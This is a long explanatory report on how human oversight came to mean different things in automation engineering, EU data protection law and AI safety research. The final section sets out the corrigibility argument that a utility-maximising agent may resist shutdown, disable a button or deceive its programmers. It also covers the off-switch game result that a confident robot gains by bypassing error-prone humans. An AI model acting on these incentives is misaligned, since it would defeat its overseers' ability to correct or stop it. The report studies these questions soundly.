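# How human oversight came to mean different things in AI safety, AI ethics and EU law

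## What the dispute is about and how to trace it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), in its loosest sense, means keeping people in a position to check, correct or stop what AI systems do. AI safety researchers, AI ethicists and lawmakers in the European Union (EU) all call for it, but they mean different things by it. Related terms are also used inconsistently. Some writers treat control, the power to steer or stop a system, as part of oversight, while others treat it as separate. The use of "human-in-the-loop" may be even less consistent. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that people use it both for someone who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation.

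These differences might be harmless if each community has its own problem and uses a common word for its own solution. It would be more worrying if each settled on a meaning early, built it into research methods, guidelines or law, and so overlooked a real disagreement about what oversight has to achieve.

### One office and five questions

An imagined benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day. An AI system screens each claim and recommends paying or refusing it, and no result takes effect until one of five caseworkers signs it off. Each caseworker handles 200 claims, which leaves 2.4 minutes per claim in an eight-hour day with no breaks. A caseworker who spends ten minutes on one claim in ten has about 93 seconds for each of the rest.

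To decide whether an arrangement counts as human oversight, it helps to ask who oversees, what they oversee, when, with what power, and for what purpose.

The five caseworkers are the obvious overseers, but someone else chose the system, set the staffing and could switch the system off. The EU's AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it (here, the office). Either might have a better claim to be overseeing than a caseworker with a queue. The caseworkers see one result at a time. If the system refuses one group of claimants more often than another, that pattern is visible only across hundreds of claims, and the arrangement doesn't show it to anyone. The caseworkers act after the recommendation and before the payment or refusal, so they have no part in the system's design or in any later appeal.

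Power is harder to judge. A caseworker can block a decision by withholding a signature. Baum and Laux call this kind of position a gate, and by their definition a mandatory sign-off puts a human in the loop even if it has become routine. But they do not consider this oversight. In their scheme, an overseer stands outside a process and needs the information, ability and authority to correct it. The caseworkers are a required step inside the process, although one person can hold both roles.

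The office could also want oversight for different purposes. It might want the caseworkers to catch wrong refusals, every claimant to have a named person who answers for the decision, or somebody to be able to notice that the system has started behaving oddly and shut it down. Two minutes and twenty-four seconds could be enough for one of these purposes and far too little for another. Whether the office has human oversight depends heavily on which purpose counts, and the three communities start from different ones.

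### Three communities

AI safety researchers study how to build systems that do what people want. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) defines the field as the interdisciplinary study of building systems aligned with the structure of human values. Safety researchers typically worry that a capable system will pursue something its makers did not intend, and that the makers will fail to notice or be unable to correct it. They publish at machine learning conferences, in preprints, in AI companies' own reports and on online forums. They hope that oversight will keep a system correctable even when it knows more than its supervisors. In the benefits office, they would look at the model and its training before looking at the caseworkers.

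AI ethicists start from the people affected by AI systems. They worry about discrimination, decisions that treat a person as a data point, and harm that nobody answers for. They publish in philosophy, law and social science journals, at conferences on fairness and accountability, and in the many statements of principle issued by companies, governments and expert groups. Many of them think oversight should leave an identifiable human responsible for what happens to the person affected.

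EU lawmakers (the Commission, which proposes legislation, and the Parliament and Council, which adopt it) must write enforceable rules. They worry about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and about 27 member states each making their own rules. Their texts are regulations, official guidance and harmonised standards, which turn legal requirements into technical detail. They hope to make oversight a duty that a provider can build in, a deployer can carry out and an authority can check. Article 14 of the AI Act is roughly an attempt to do this. In 2021, Dobbe and colleagues doubted that such standards could reconcile what users need across many particular settings.

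This report separates these groups for analysis, but people often cross between them. For example, one author of *Hard Choices* worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, an AI safety institute. Yet *Hard Choices* argues that mathematics alone cannot settle what "safe" means and that developers must deliberate with the people affected. It presents this as an argument about safety, though it is the kind an ethicist or political theorist would make. People within each group also disagree a good deal with one another.

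### How meanings settle: bicycles and museums

Science and technology studies (STS) examines how scientific facts and technologies become settled. Much of its vocabulary for this comes from *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984), whose main example is the Victorian bicycle.

In the 1870s and 1880s the standard bicycle was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a rider pedalling at a given rate could go faster only on a bigger wheel. Young athletic men saw the high-wheeler as a fast, virile machine, and makers built larger front wheels for them; the Rudge Ordinary of 1892 had a 56-inch wheel. To women and older men, it was a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars when the wheel struck a stone. That view led to designs with lower front wheels and saddles set further back, such as the Xtraordinary of 1878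 and Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879. Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretive flexibility" to describe how different groups give the same object different meanings, which then lead to different designs.

The idea matters because it applies to design. Pinch and Bijker borrow a point from the sociologist Michael Mulkay, who thought it easy to show that television means different things in different settings, but much harder to show that people differ over what counts as a working television set. Similarly, an engineer and a philosopher unsurprisingly have different associations with the word "oversight", but it matters much more if they would disagree about whether the benefits office's arrangement works and would rebuild it differently.

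In this approach, a relevant social group is a set of people who share one meaning of the object. It can be an organisation or a loose collection of individuals, and it need not include users. Pinch and Bijker count anti-cyclists as a relevant group, some of whom threw stones at riders. They also split groups whose members turn out not to share one meaning, so they treat women cyclists as a separate group.

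Closure is the point at which a dispute stops. Pinch and Bijker say this happens when the relevant groups see the problem as solved, even if nobody has solved it. They describe two routes, one of which is rhetorical closure, where somebody declares the problem gone. An advertisement for the Facile bicycle promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. Their example from physics is closer to how academic fields behave. In 1967 Robert Dicke claimed to have measured a bulge at the Sun's equator, which cast doubt on Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit. A later measurement by Henry Hill contradicted Dicke, and whenever the issue resurfaced, physicists cited Hill's result to dismiss it without exploring possible loopholes in the experiment.

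The other way to end a dispute is to redefine the problem. Dunlop and other backers offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Most engineers thought it was a monstrosity, the public laughed at how it looked, and sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not see vibration as a problem. Then riders won races with it. The tyre became the answer to "how to go as fast as possible", which settled the argument for the public and the sporting cyclists. Pinch and Bijker add that this outcome was not inevitable, since someone could have objected that a race track is a poor test of a bicycle meant for ordinary roads.

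The dispute over oversight could close by either route. Closure would be rhetorical if an organisation announced that a human signs off every decision and treated the matter as settled. Redefinition would replace "do reviewers catch the errors?" with "does the screen let reviewers intervene?", which a designer can answer without watching a reviewer at work. Neither kind of closure has to last. Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* applied the same method to a much later bicycle and linked it to a change in how the industry manufactured.

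A word can also go undisputed without closure. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the history of a zoology museum at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers, a wealthy patron and university administrators all contributed to the museum for different reasons, and the study found that they could cooperate without agreeing. They were connected by boundary objects, things "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and still "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". One of these objects was California. The amateurs' and biologists' maps of the state had the same outline, but the amateurs' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps had shaded areas for ecological zones.

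If oversight is a boundary object, its several meanings are not a defect. Lawmakers can define it broadly and let engineers and ethicists supply the details. But the label is easy to apply too loosely. Star complained in a later essay, *This is Not a Boundary Object*, that users of the concept had concentrated on interpretive flexibility and neglected its other components, including the information and work arrangements that the object has to serve. To qualify, a word has to help the groups do something together, not just appeal to all of them.

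The museum also suggests how cooperation can hide a disagreement. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, gave collectors strict instructions on labelling specimens and taking notes. According to Star and Griesemer, this focus on "how" tended to push aside differences over "why". That mostly helped the museum, since a trapper's view of evolution made no difference to the label. With oversight, much of the disagreement is about "why". Star later observed, in a passage that Samuel Moore quotes, that administrators and regulators often try to standardise boundary objects over time. In Katie King's summary, Star thought that each new standard leaves some cases outside its categories, and that those cases need new boundary objects.

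### Who goes missing

The main objection to these tools is that they favour people who already have a voice. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a later statement of the method, counts a group as relevant when its members explicitly give the object a meaning, which by definition excludes people who never got to speak. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, trace this line of criticism to several writers, including the political theorist Langdon Winner. They write that the approach tacitly assumes all the relevant groups are present and equal. The usual research technique makes the problem worse, because researchers ask a few participants to name the other groups, and participants may not name those they have shut out. The method also does not explain why one group's meaning prevailed over another's.

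*The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* defends the tools against Winner, arguing that they do not commit anyone to moral indifference and that related concepts have helped to reveal "which decisions never land on the agenda at all". That seems right, but only for a researcher who looks for such decisions.

Klein and Kleinman's own remedy is to choose some categories before examining the material, then check who is missing from it. The five questions provide those categories for oversight. If a community's definition omits who oversees or what power they have, we can see the gap even if no member of the community ever complained of it. A second precaution, from Star's essay *Residual Categories* (2010), is to look for the people a classification leaves in its "none of the above" box. In the benefits office, the claimant is in that box, because the arrangement describes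 what the system and the caseworkers do but gives no role to the person whose rent depends on the result. The caseworkers are partly in it too, since they sign decisions at a pace someone else set. To explain why one meaning won, we need to look at who could write it into a law, a standard or a test that others had to pass.

These precautions have limits. They can show that a definition had no place for claimants. They cannot supply what claimants would have said.

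### What settling too early would mean

It is easy to claim in hindsight that the meanings of oversight settled too early, so we need to define the terms of that claim before examining the evidence.

Closure within a community would show in its routine writing. Authors would state a definition without defending it, or cite an earlier text instead of arguing for it. Tests, laws or standards would be written as if the definition were settled, and people would stop discussing rival meanings they had once argued for. Frequent use of the word doesn't prove closure, because people can use a word for decades while disagreeing about what it means. Stabilisation, in which definitions, methods, laws and standards gradually make one meaning more fixed, is evidence of closure, but there is no closure while the argument continues.

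Closure was premature if three conditions hold together:

1. When the meaning hardened, people already disagreed about at least one of the five questions, or the meaning rested on an assumption about human or machine behaviour that nobody had properly tested.
2. The settled meaning took that disagreement or assumption out of view, so that someone working from the definition had no reason to raise it.
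3. This made a practical difference. Some rule, test or system passed as adequate oversight when it would have failed under an answer that the definition left out.

The first condition concerns what people knew or could have checked at the time. A definition was not premature just because it turned out to be wrong. Pinch and Bijker warn against reading the history of the bicycle backwards from the design that won, and the same caution applies to definitions that lost.

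Several findings would count against the claim. If members of a community kept arguing openly about what oversight is for, there was no closure to call premature. If the communities knew they meant different things and said so, no disagreement was hidden, and if they were working on separate problems that happen to share a word, they did not disagree. Evidence that they cooperated well across their different meanings would favour the boundary-object reading. Signs that the meanings stayed easy to revise would also count against the claim, because a field needs some working definition before it can test anything, and one that researchers or lawmakers changed promptly when results came in served that purpose. The answer could also differ between communities, since a research group can drop a definition in its next paper, while a legislature has to amend a law.

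## Operators and data subjects: two origins, 1940s to 1995

The vocabulary of human oversight comes from engineering and data protection law, and both origins are older than the present argument about AI. In engineering, the human is a component that helps keep a machine on course. In data protection law, the human is the person an organisation is making a decision about. European lawmakers came to call this person the data subject, and the rules they passed in 1978 and 1995 do not mention a human "in the loop".

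### The operator in the loop

In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped shape the study of man-machine systems, dates automation to roughly the 1940s. He defines it as what machines do for people faster, more accurately and more efficiently than people could. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the field's history into three fifteen-year phases. From 1940, engineers studied the displays and controls through which a person worked a machine. They then modelled the whole control loop, including the human operator. In the last phase, which ended in 1985, they used computers to help operators decide and to carry out the decisions.

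A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and turns the heat up or down, which changes the next measurement. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result comes back as an input. A heater on a timer is an open loop because nothing measures the room. In a 1983 chapter for the US National Research Council, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues use the thermostat as a small example of the controllers in chemical plants and power stations. An operator in such a plant can switch a controller to manual and become part of the loop, reading the dial and turning the valve. Engineers can then ask the same questions about the operator as about any other part, such as how quickly it responds and how often it fails.

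Supervisory control came from the problem of operating a robot on the Moon from Earth. A radio signal takes about three seconds to get there and back, so an operator steering a robot arm sees each movement late. If the operator keeps moving in the meantime, they are correcting for an old picture, and the arm becomes unstable. They can instead make one small movement at a time and wait three seconds after each, but forty movements would take two minutes in waiting alone. In 1967 Sheridan and W. R. Ferrell proposed putting a computer on the Moon and having the operator send it a whole segment of the task. The computer would use its own sensors to carry out the segment and deal with obstacles, so a delay between segments would hardly matter.

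The human now works in a slower loop around the fast one. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control as a person starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan and colleagues give the supervisor five roles: planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience. The caseworkers in the imagined benefits office monitor and intervene one claim at a time, but somebody else plans and programs.

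By 1983 "in the loop" could also describe what a person knew. Sheridan and colleagues worried about operators who have nothing to do for long periods and then suddenly have to diagnose a fault. An operator who is not "in the loop" has not kept up with events and needs time to catch up. A caseworker who signs every claim is in the loop in the thermostat sense, but may know almost nothing about how the system has been behaving.

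### From approval to veto

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank thought that nobody yet knew how to build a fully autonomous machine for such work, so they set out the possibilities between human control and full autonomy. Their table ran to three pages, but most later writers use a condensed list, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce and criticise in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. In substance, the list is as follows.

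| Level | What the computer does | What is left for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decide and act |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choose among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Take it or do something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Carries it out after a limited time unless the human objects | Veto in time |
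| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Find out afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | Ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it decides to | Wait to hear |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for oversight because it changes what happens when the human overseer, who can prevent the action from the same screen at either level, does nothing. If a caseworker is ill for a day and 200 claims go unsigned, the claims wait at level 5. At level 6, with a one-day veto period, all 200 recommendations take effect, including the wrong refusals.

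Later writers call an arrangement like level 5 human-in-the-loop and one like level 6 human-on-the-loop, where the system runs by itself and a human can step in. Neither is safer in general. Waiting for approval hurts claimants who need the money, and an undersea vehicle that has lost contact with its operator should probably surface without it.

The length of the veto period also matters, and the wording on it changed. In the 1978 table, as Johnson and colleagues excerpt it, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed list gives the human only "a restricted time to veto", so a designer using that list could allow ten seconds and still call the system level 6.

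Johnson and colleagues think the list has misled designers, and they favour a rival approach that starts from how people and machines depend on each other. Their best evidence is the title of the 1978 table, which limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but researchers went on to apply the levels to whole systems and teams. Sheridan later wrote that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels run in order. At level 3 the computer only narrows the options, but if the human has no other way to learn what the options were, the computer may have more or less made the decision.

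This is a fairly clear case of stabilisation without closure. A long table became ten lines that anyone could copy, and those lines became a common way to talk about autonomy, though researchers kept proposing alternatives, including systems that change their level of autonomy while running. But people lost sight of the original title, which limited the scale to a single step. That limit matters for the benefits office because the scale can describe how the office decides one claim, but not a pattern of refusals across hundreds of claims.

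Engineers also had not agreed on whether people or machines should have final authority. Sheridan and colleagues described people's ultimate authority over machines as conventional wisdom, but admitted that, for real systems, specialists were usually "ill prepared to assert which should have authority". They listed the question as a research topic.

### What automation leaves for people to do

According to the same chapter, designers of high-risk systems would have liked to replace operators with automation. They feared human error but depended on people to step in when the automation failed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by a psychologist at University College London, analyzed how this affects the operators who remain.

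Her argument starts from how designers divide the work. They automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they cannot think how to automate. Most of these involve checking that the automatic system is working, or taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it isn't.

Operators need practice to take over a plant skillfully. Experienced process operators can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade when people don't use them, so an expert who has been monitoring for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. When the output swings, this operator will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy. Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which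 calls for more skill than normal running does.

Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they also need to know what it is doing now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who must respond to an emergency at once doesn't have that time. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, whose successors would never have run the plant by hand.

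Bainbridge thought that even basic monitoring was impossible for a human operator. Experiments on vigilance, going back to Mackworth in 1950, had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A large plant also has a great many alarms. In one new nuclear plant, according to Sheridan and colleagues, a loss-of-coolant accident would set off 500 in the first minute and 800 in the second. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

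Even a perfectly alert operator cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen if the computer decides faster and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls such monitoring "an impossible task". AI safety researchers later started from much the same problem.

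Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, and some of it applies to offices better than the rest. The half-hour limit concerns rare signals, so it doesn't fit a caseworker who gets a new claim every 2.4 minutes and has too much to look at. The point about practice seems to apply, since someone who only signs recommendations will rarely assess a claim from scratch. Even in Bainbridge's own field, the effects of automation were mixed. She cites work by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better results on a single loop, while an autopilot improved results in a complex cockpit simulator.

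She accepted automation but suggested changes to it. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. If a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Adding a sign-off box to a screen does not make the decisions any easier to follow.

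Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained.

### The person in the file

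French legislators in the 1970s were worried about the data subject rather than the operator. A news report had revealed a government plan, known as SAFARI, to link the data the state held on each citizen through a single identifier. The scandal led to a data protection law with a provision on automated decisions. Early data protection laws elsewhere, such as that of the German state of Hesse, had no similar provision. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the provision from the first French draft to current EU law.

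The draft of August 1976 barred courts and public authorities from basing any decision that involved assessing human conduct solely on automated processing of information. Act 78-17 of 1978 split this rule in two. The first part extended the ban to private bodies as well as public authorities, but only where the processing produced a profile of the person or their personality. The second part barred courts from basing a judgment that assessed someone's conduct even partly on such a profile. Djeffal notes that this ruled out even software that merely supported the judge.

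If the benefits office's screening counted as profiling of this kind, the law would have barred the office from letting the system decide alone. Because five caseworkers signed the results, the office could easily have argued that the system was not the sole basis for its decisions, but a court with the same arrangement would still have broken the law.

A 1977 parliamentary report gives the legislators' reasons. They had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their "humane character". They also feared a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially in decisions that required interpreting the law. They accepted that human decisions could be wrong, so their case did not depend on people being more accurate than computers. Djeffal points out that they were mostly imagining the future and had no particular system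 in mind.

Few countries followed France at first. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty of 1981, did not cover automated decisions. The European Commission took up the French idea in 1990, proposing a right for individuals not to be subject to such decisions, with no exceptions. The European Parliament wanted to allow some automated decisions, including those the person had consented to. In return, it proposed a right to learn and challenge the information and arguments behind an unfavourable result. The Commission's amended proposal of 1992 permitted automated decisions in connection with contracts or under a specific law, but the Commission refused to add an exception for consent.

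Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which every member state had to put into national law, was narrower than the French original in some ways and broader in others. It gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects on them or significantly affected them, if the decision was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. One exception allowed automated decisions that gave a person a contract they had asked for, so a bank could approve a loan automatically. The bank could refuse one automatically only if it had suitable safeguards, such as a way for the customer to put their point of view. A law could also authorise automated decisions if it laid down safeguards.

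The Commission had given a reason for the rule with each of its proposals. In 1990 it argued that people would lose any influence over decisions that institutions based only on their "data shadow". In 1992 it warned that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to a computer's output, because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and abdicate responsibility. Psychologists now call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Bainbridge had described conditions that would encourage it in 1983.

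The 1992 warning concerns an official who defers to the machine, but Article 15 covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. On a plain reading, it did not cover a decision that an official had signed. The French rule for courts would have covered such a decision, but the Directive had no equivalent. Article 15 also did not specify what a human decision-maker had to do or know. Its one example of a safeguard was the affected person's chance to speak, and only its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, explicitly mentioned human intervention.

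When the rule was written, its drafters had already said that a human's presence might not be enough, which matters for the claim that meanings settled too early. It is harder to say whether the wording then hid that doubt, since a regulator or judge could have treated a routine signature as no decision at all.

### Why Europe and not the United States

*The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) compares how data protection and privacy law developed in Europe and the United States. Jones finds that EU and Council of Europe countries had a right to a human in the loop, meant to protect the data subject's dignity. US law had no such right and encouraged full automation as a way to establish the fairness and objectivity of computers. Jones attributes the difference to the cultural and political settings in which each body of law developed.

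In 1992 the Commission feared results that look objective and beyond dispute, while Jones says US law treated something close to this as a virtue. Both attitudes are reasonable. A program will treat two identical files identically, which a tired or prejudiced official may not. But it cannot take account of a claimant's objection that the file is wrong unless someone has built a way for it to do so.

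Culture is probably not the whole explanation, though. In 1978 France was an exception within Europe. The German federal data protection act had no such rule, and Djeffal reports that it was controversial whether to include one in the 1995 Directive at all. The French provision reached the other member states largely because a directive binds them all. If the Commission had started from the law of Hesse, there might have been no European right for Jones to compare.

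Reading Article 2 of the French Act and Article 15 as protecting dignity is also an interpretation. Neither uses the word, and the reasons Djeffal quotes concern humane decisions, responsibility and a person's influence over the outcome. These reasons are related, but a human signature does not serve them equally. It provides someone to hold responsible, but it gives claimants no influence unless the person signing has heard from them.

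*The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) had already joined the two traditions by applying Bainbridge to legislation. It examines five cases, including US railroad safety, automated telephone calls and the European right. It argues that lawmakers who face a problem with automation tend to simply put a human into the loop or take one out, and that this leaves the value they wanted to protect more exposed than before. Five cases can show that this happens, but not how often.

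Jones wants lawmakers to start with how a person and a machine work together. One of the article's examples is a 2005 online chess tournament in which two amateurs with computers beat teams of grandmasters and a supercomputer. The amateurs knew less about chess strategy but won because they were better at working with their machines, a skill that a rule counting only the humans involved would not take into account.

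### The five questions in 1995

In the engineering tradition, a trained operator or supervisor oversees a process that runs over time. The legal texts are concerned with a single decision about a single person. They require only that the decision not be made by a machine alone and don't specify who should oversee it, so any official might satisfy the requirement.

The timing also differs. Operators watch continuously and step in before or during a failure, while the legal right applies to a decision, and the person affected may give their point of view before or after it. Operators can veto, take manual control or shut the plant down. Article 15 gave power to the person affected, who could object to being judged by a machine alone, but gave the official no particular power.

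These differences arose mostly because engineers wanted to know whether the system, people included, performed well, while lawmakers wanted to know whether a person had been treated properly. These aims can conflict. Suppose the benefits system on its own would get 10 of the day's 1,000 claims wrong, and the caseworkers' interventions raise the total to 30. If only performance mattered, the office should remove the caseworkers. Under Article 15, the lower error rate would not be enough, because a claimant refused by the machine alone might still have a right to object unless an exception applied. If the caseworkers heard every claimant, gave reasons and put their names to the result, but still made 30 mistakes, an engineer would consider the system worse than the machine alone, while a lawyer might think it treated people properly.

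Each tradition also left out someone the other had studied closely. Bainbridge explained in detail what the person at the controls needs to do the job, but the arrangements she described gave no role to the people affected by the results. Article 15 was about those people, but it did not require that the official whose involvement kept a decision from being fully automated have the time, skill or information to disagree with the computer.

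## AI safety: from the control problem to scalable oversight, 1960 to 2018

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the difficulty of monitoring a computer that outpaces its operator, much the same problem that Bainbridge raised in 1983. Bainbridge wanted to know how it affected the operator, while Wiener also worried about the purpose people had given the machine. AI safety researchers later concentrated on this second concern.

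### Machines too fast to correct

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular view that people can always interfere with a machine because they built it. His main example was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought people could in principle work out how such a machine reached its moves, but perhaps only long after the game had ended, when their criticism would be useless.

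An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which patients with healthy muscles cannot stand because they get no information about the position of their limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could stop production on any day, but goes bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

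Wiener wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with what the machines could do. When a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, he thought people must make sure beforehand that they have given it the goal they actually want. Improving people's understanding requires work on displays, training and pace, which is roughly what Sheridan and Bainbridge did, but getting the goal right requires work on the machine itself.

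### The control problem

Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both fully intelligent and fully obedient. Five years later the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that the first machine to far surpass human intellect would be humanity's last necessary invention, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) quotes Good's prediction and treats such a machine as a serious risk to human survival. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, called the question of how to control a superintelligence the "control problem".

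According to *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's notes on the book, Bostrom described two problems in which one party relies on another to carry out its wishes: a sponsor needs its employees to build what it asked for, and the developers need the AI to do what they want. Bostrom thought developers would have to either shape the AI's goals or limit what it could do, for example by isolating it or setting hidden tests that trigger a shutdown. He did not think it was enough to watch how the AI behaved. John Danaher, explaining the argument for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, notes that either method has to be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over people. On this view, most of the work of oversight comes before the AI is dangerous.

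Some readers were unconvinced. The notes quote Brian Clegg, a reviewer who thought people could always pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, expected engineers to change any algorithm whose decisions they disliked, and thought most of the friction would come from people disagreeing about what they wanted. A political scientist in the group complained that the others kept writing "we", although real politics involves many sides with conflicting values. Technical researchers went on to study whether people would be able to shut an AI system down, but mostly did not address who "we" referred to.

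### Why a machine might resist correction

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that engineers could always change the algorithm. Three of the four worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from very advanced AI. They call a system "corrigible" if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it. The paper's venue was a workshop on AI and ethics, as MIRI announced in *New paper* (2014).

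Their argument concerns an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score on some measure U. If its programmers realise they specified U wrongly and try to replace it, the change scores badly on U because the agent would then stop pursuing U. The agent ranks its options only by U, so learning that the programmers meant something else makes no difference. Shutdown also scores badly, since an agent that is off earns no more U. The argument requires an agent that can find ways to interfere, such as disabling the shutdown button or misleading the programmers, but not one with a survival instinct.

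Soares and colleagues required a corrigible agent to tolerate attempts to alter or stop it, and preferably to help. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems. To study a small part of this, they imagined an agent with a shutdown button and set five conditions for its measure U:

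1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third conditions are in tension. Suppose an agent expects 10 points for finishing its task, and there is a 50% chance the programmers will press the button. If shutting down earns 2 points, the agent expects 6 on average, but it can get 9 by giving up one point to make sure nobody presses the button. If shutting down earns 20 points, the agent expects 15, but it can get 20 by provoking the programmers into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something harmful. Only a shutdown reward close to 10 removes both incentives.

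Stuart Armstrong devised a technique called utility indifference, which makes an agent value being shut down as much as continuing to run, even as its expectations change. But because the technique makes up for whatever the agent loses in a shutdown, the agent will not give up even the smallest amount of value to make the machinery it builds obey the shutdown button. It can also gain from strange bets. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It can raise this to 10 by building an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, when the agent gets 10 points, so it values a shutdown at 10 as well. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was far from solved.

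They used the button as a small formal model of correction in general, and did not expect anyone to attach a literal one. The overseers in this model are always "the programmers", and a correction is whatever they regard as one. If the provider of the benefits system decided that too many claimants were getting paid and altered the system to refuse more of them, a corrigible system would cooperate.

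### What it is worth to wait for a human

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried making the machine uncertain instead of indifferent. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, and its goal is to maximise U. The human can tell whether U is positive, but the robot has only probabilities. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

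If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0), where E[U] is the probability-weighted average of U. If it waits for a human who never errs, the human allows the action when U is positive and stops it otherwise, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never lower than max(E[U], 0), and it is higher whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

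For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

| What the robot does | If U = +10 | If U = −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Waits for a human who errs at rate e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 8 − 12e |

Waiting for a perfect human is worth 4 more than acting at once, because it avoids the expected loss from the bad action (0.2 × 20). A human who errs with probability e will sometimes block the good action and sometimes allow the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10(1 − e) − 0.2 × 20e, or 8 − 12e. This equals the 4 from acting at once when e is 1/3, so if the human is wrong more than a third of the time, the robot does better by bypassing them.

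The threshold depends on how sure the robot is that the action is good. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so a human error rate of 2% makes waiting the worse choice. A robot that is certain the action is good should bypass any human who might wrongly stop it. The paper's own model of error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but it has the same trade-off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch.

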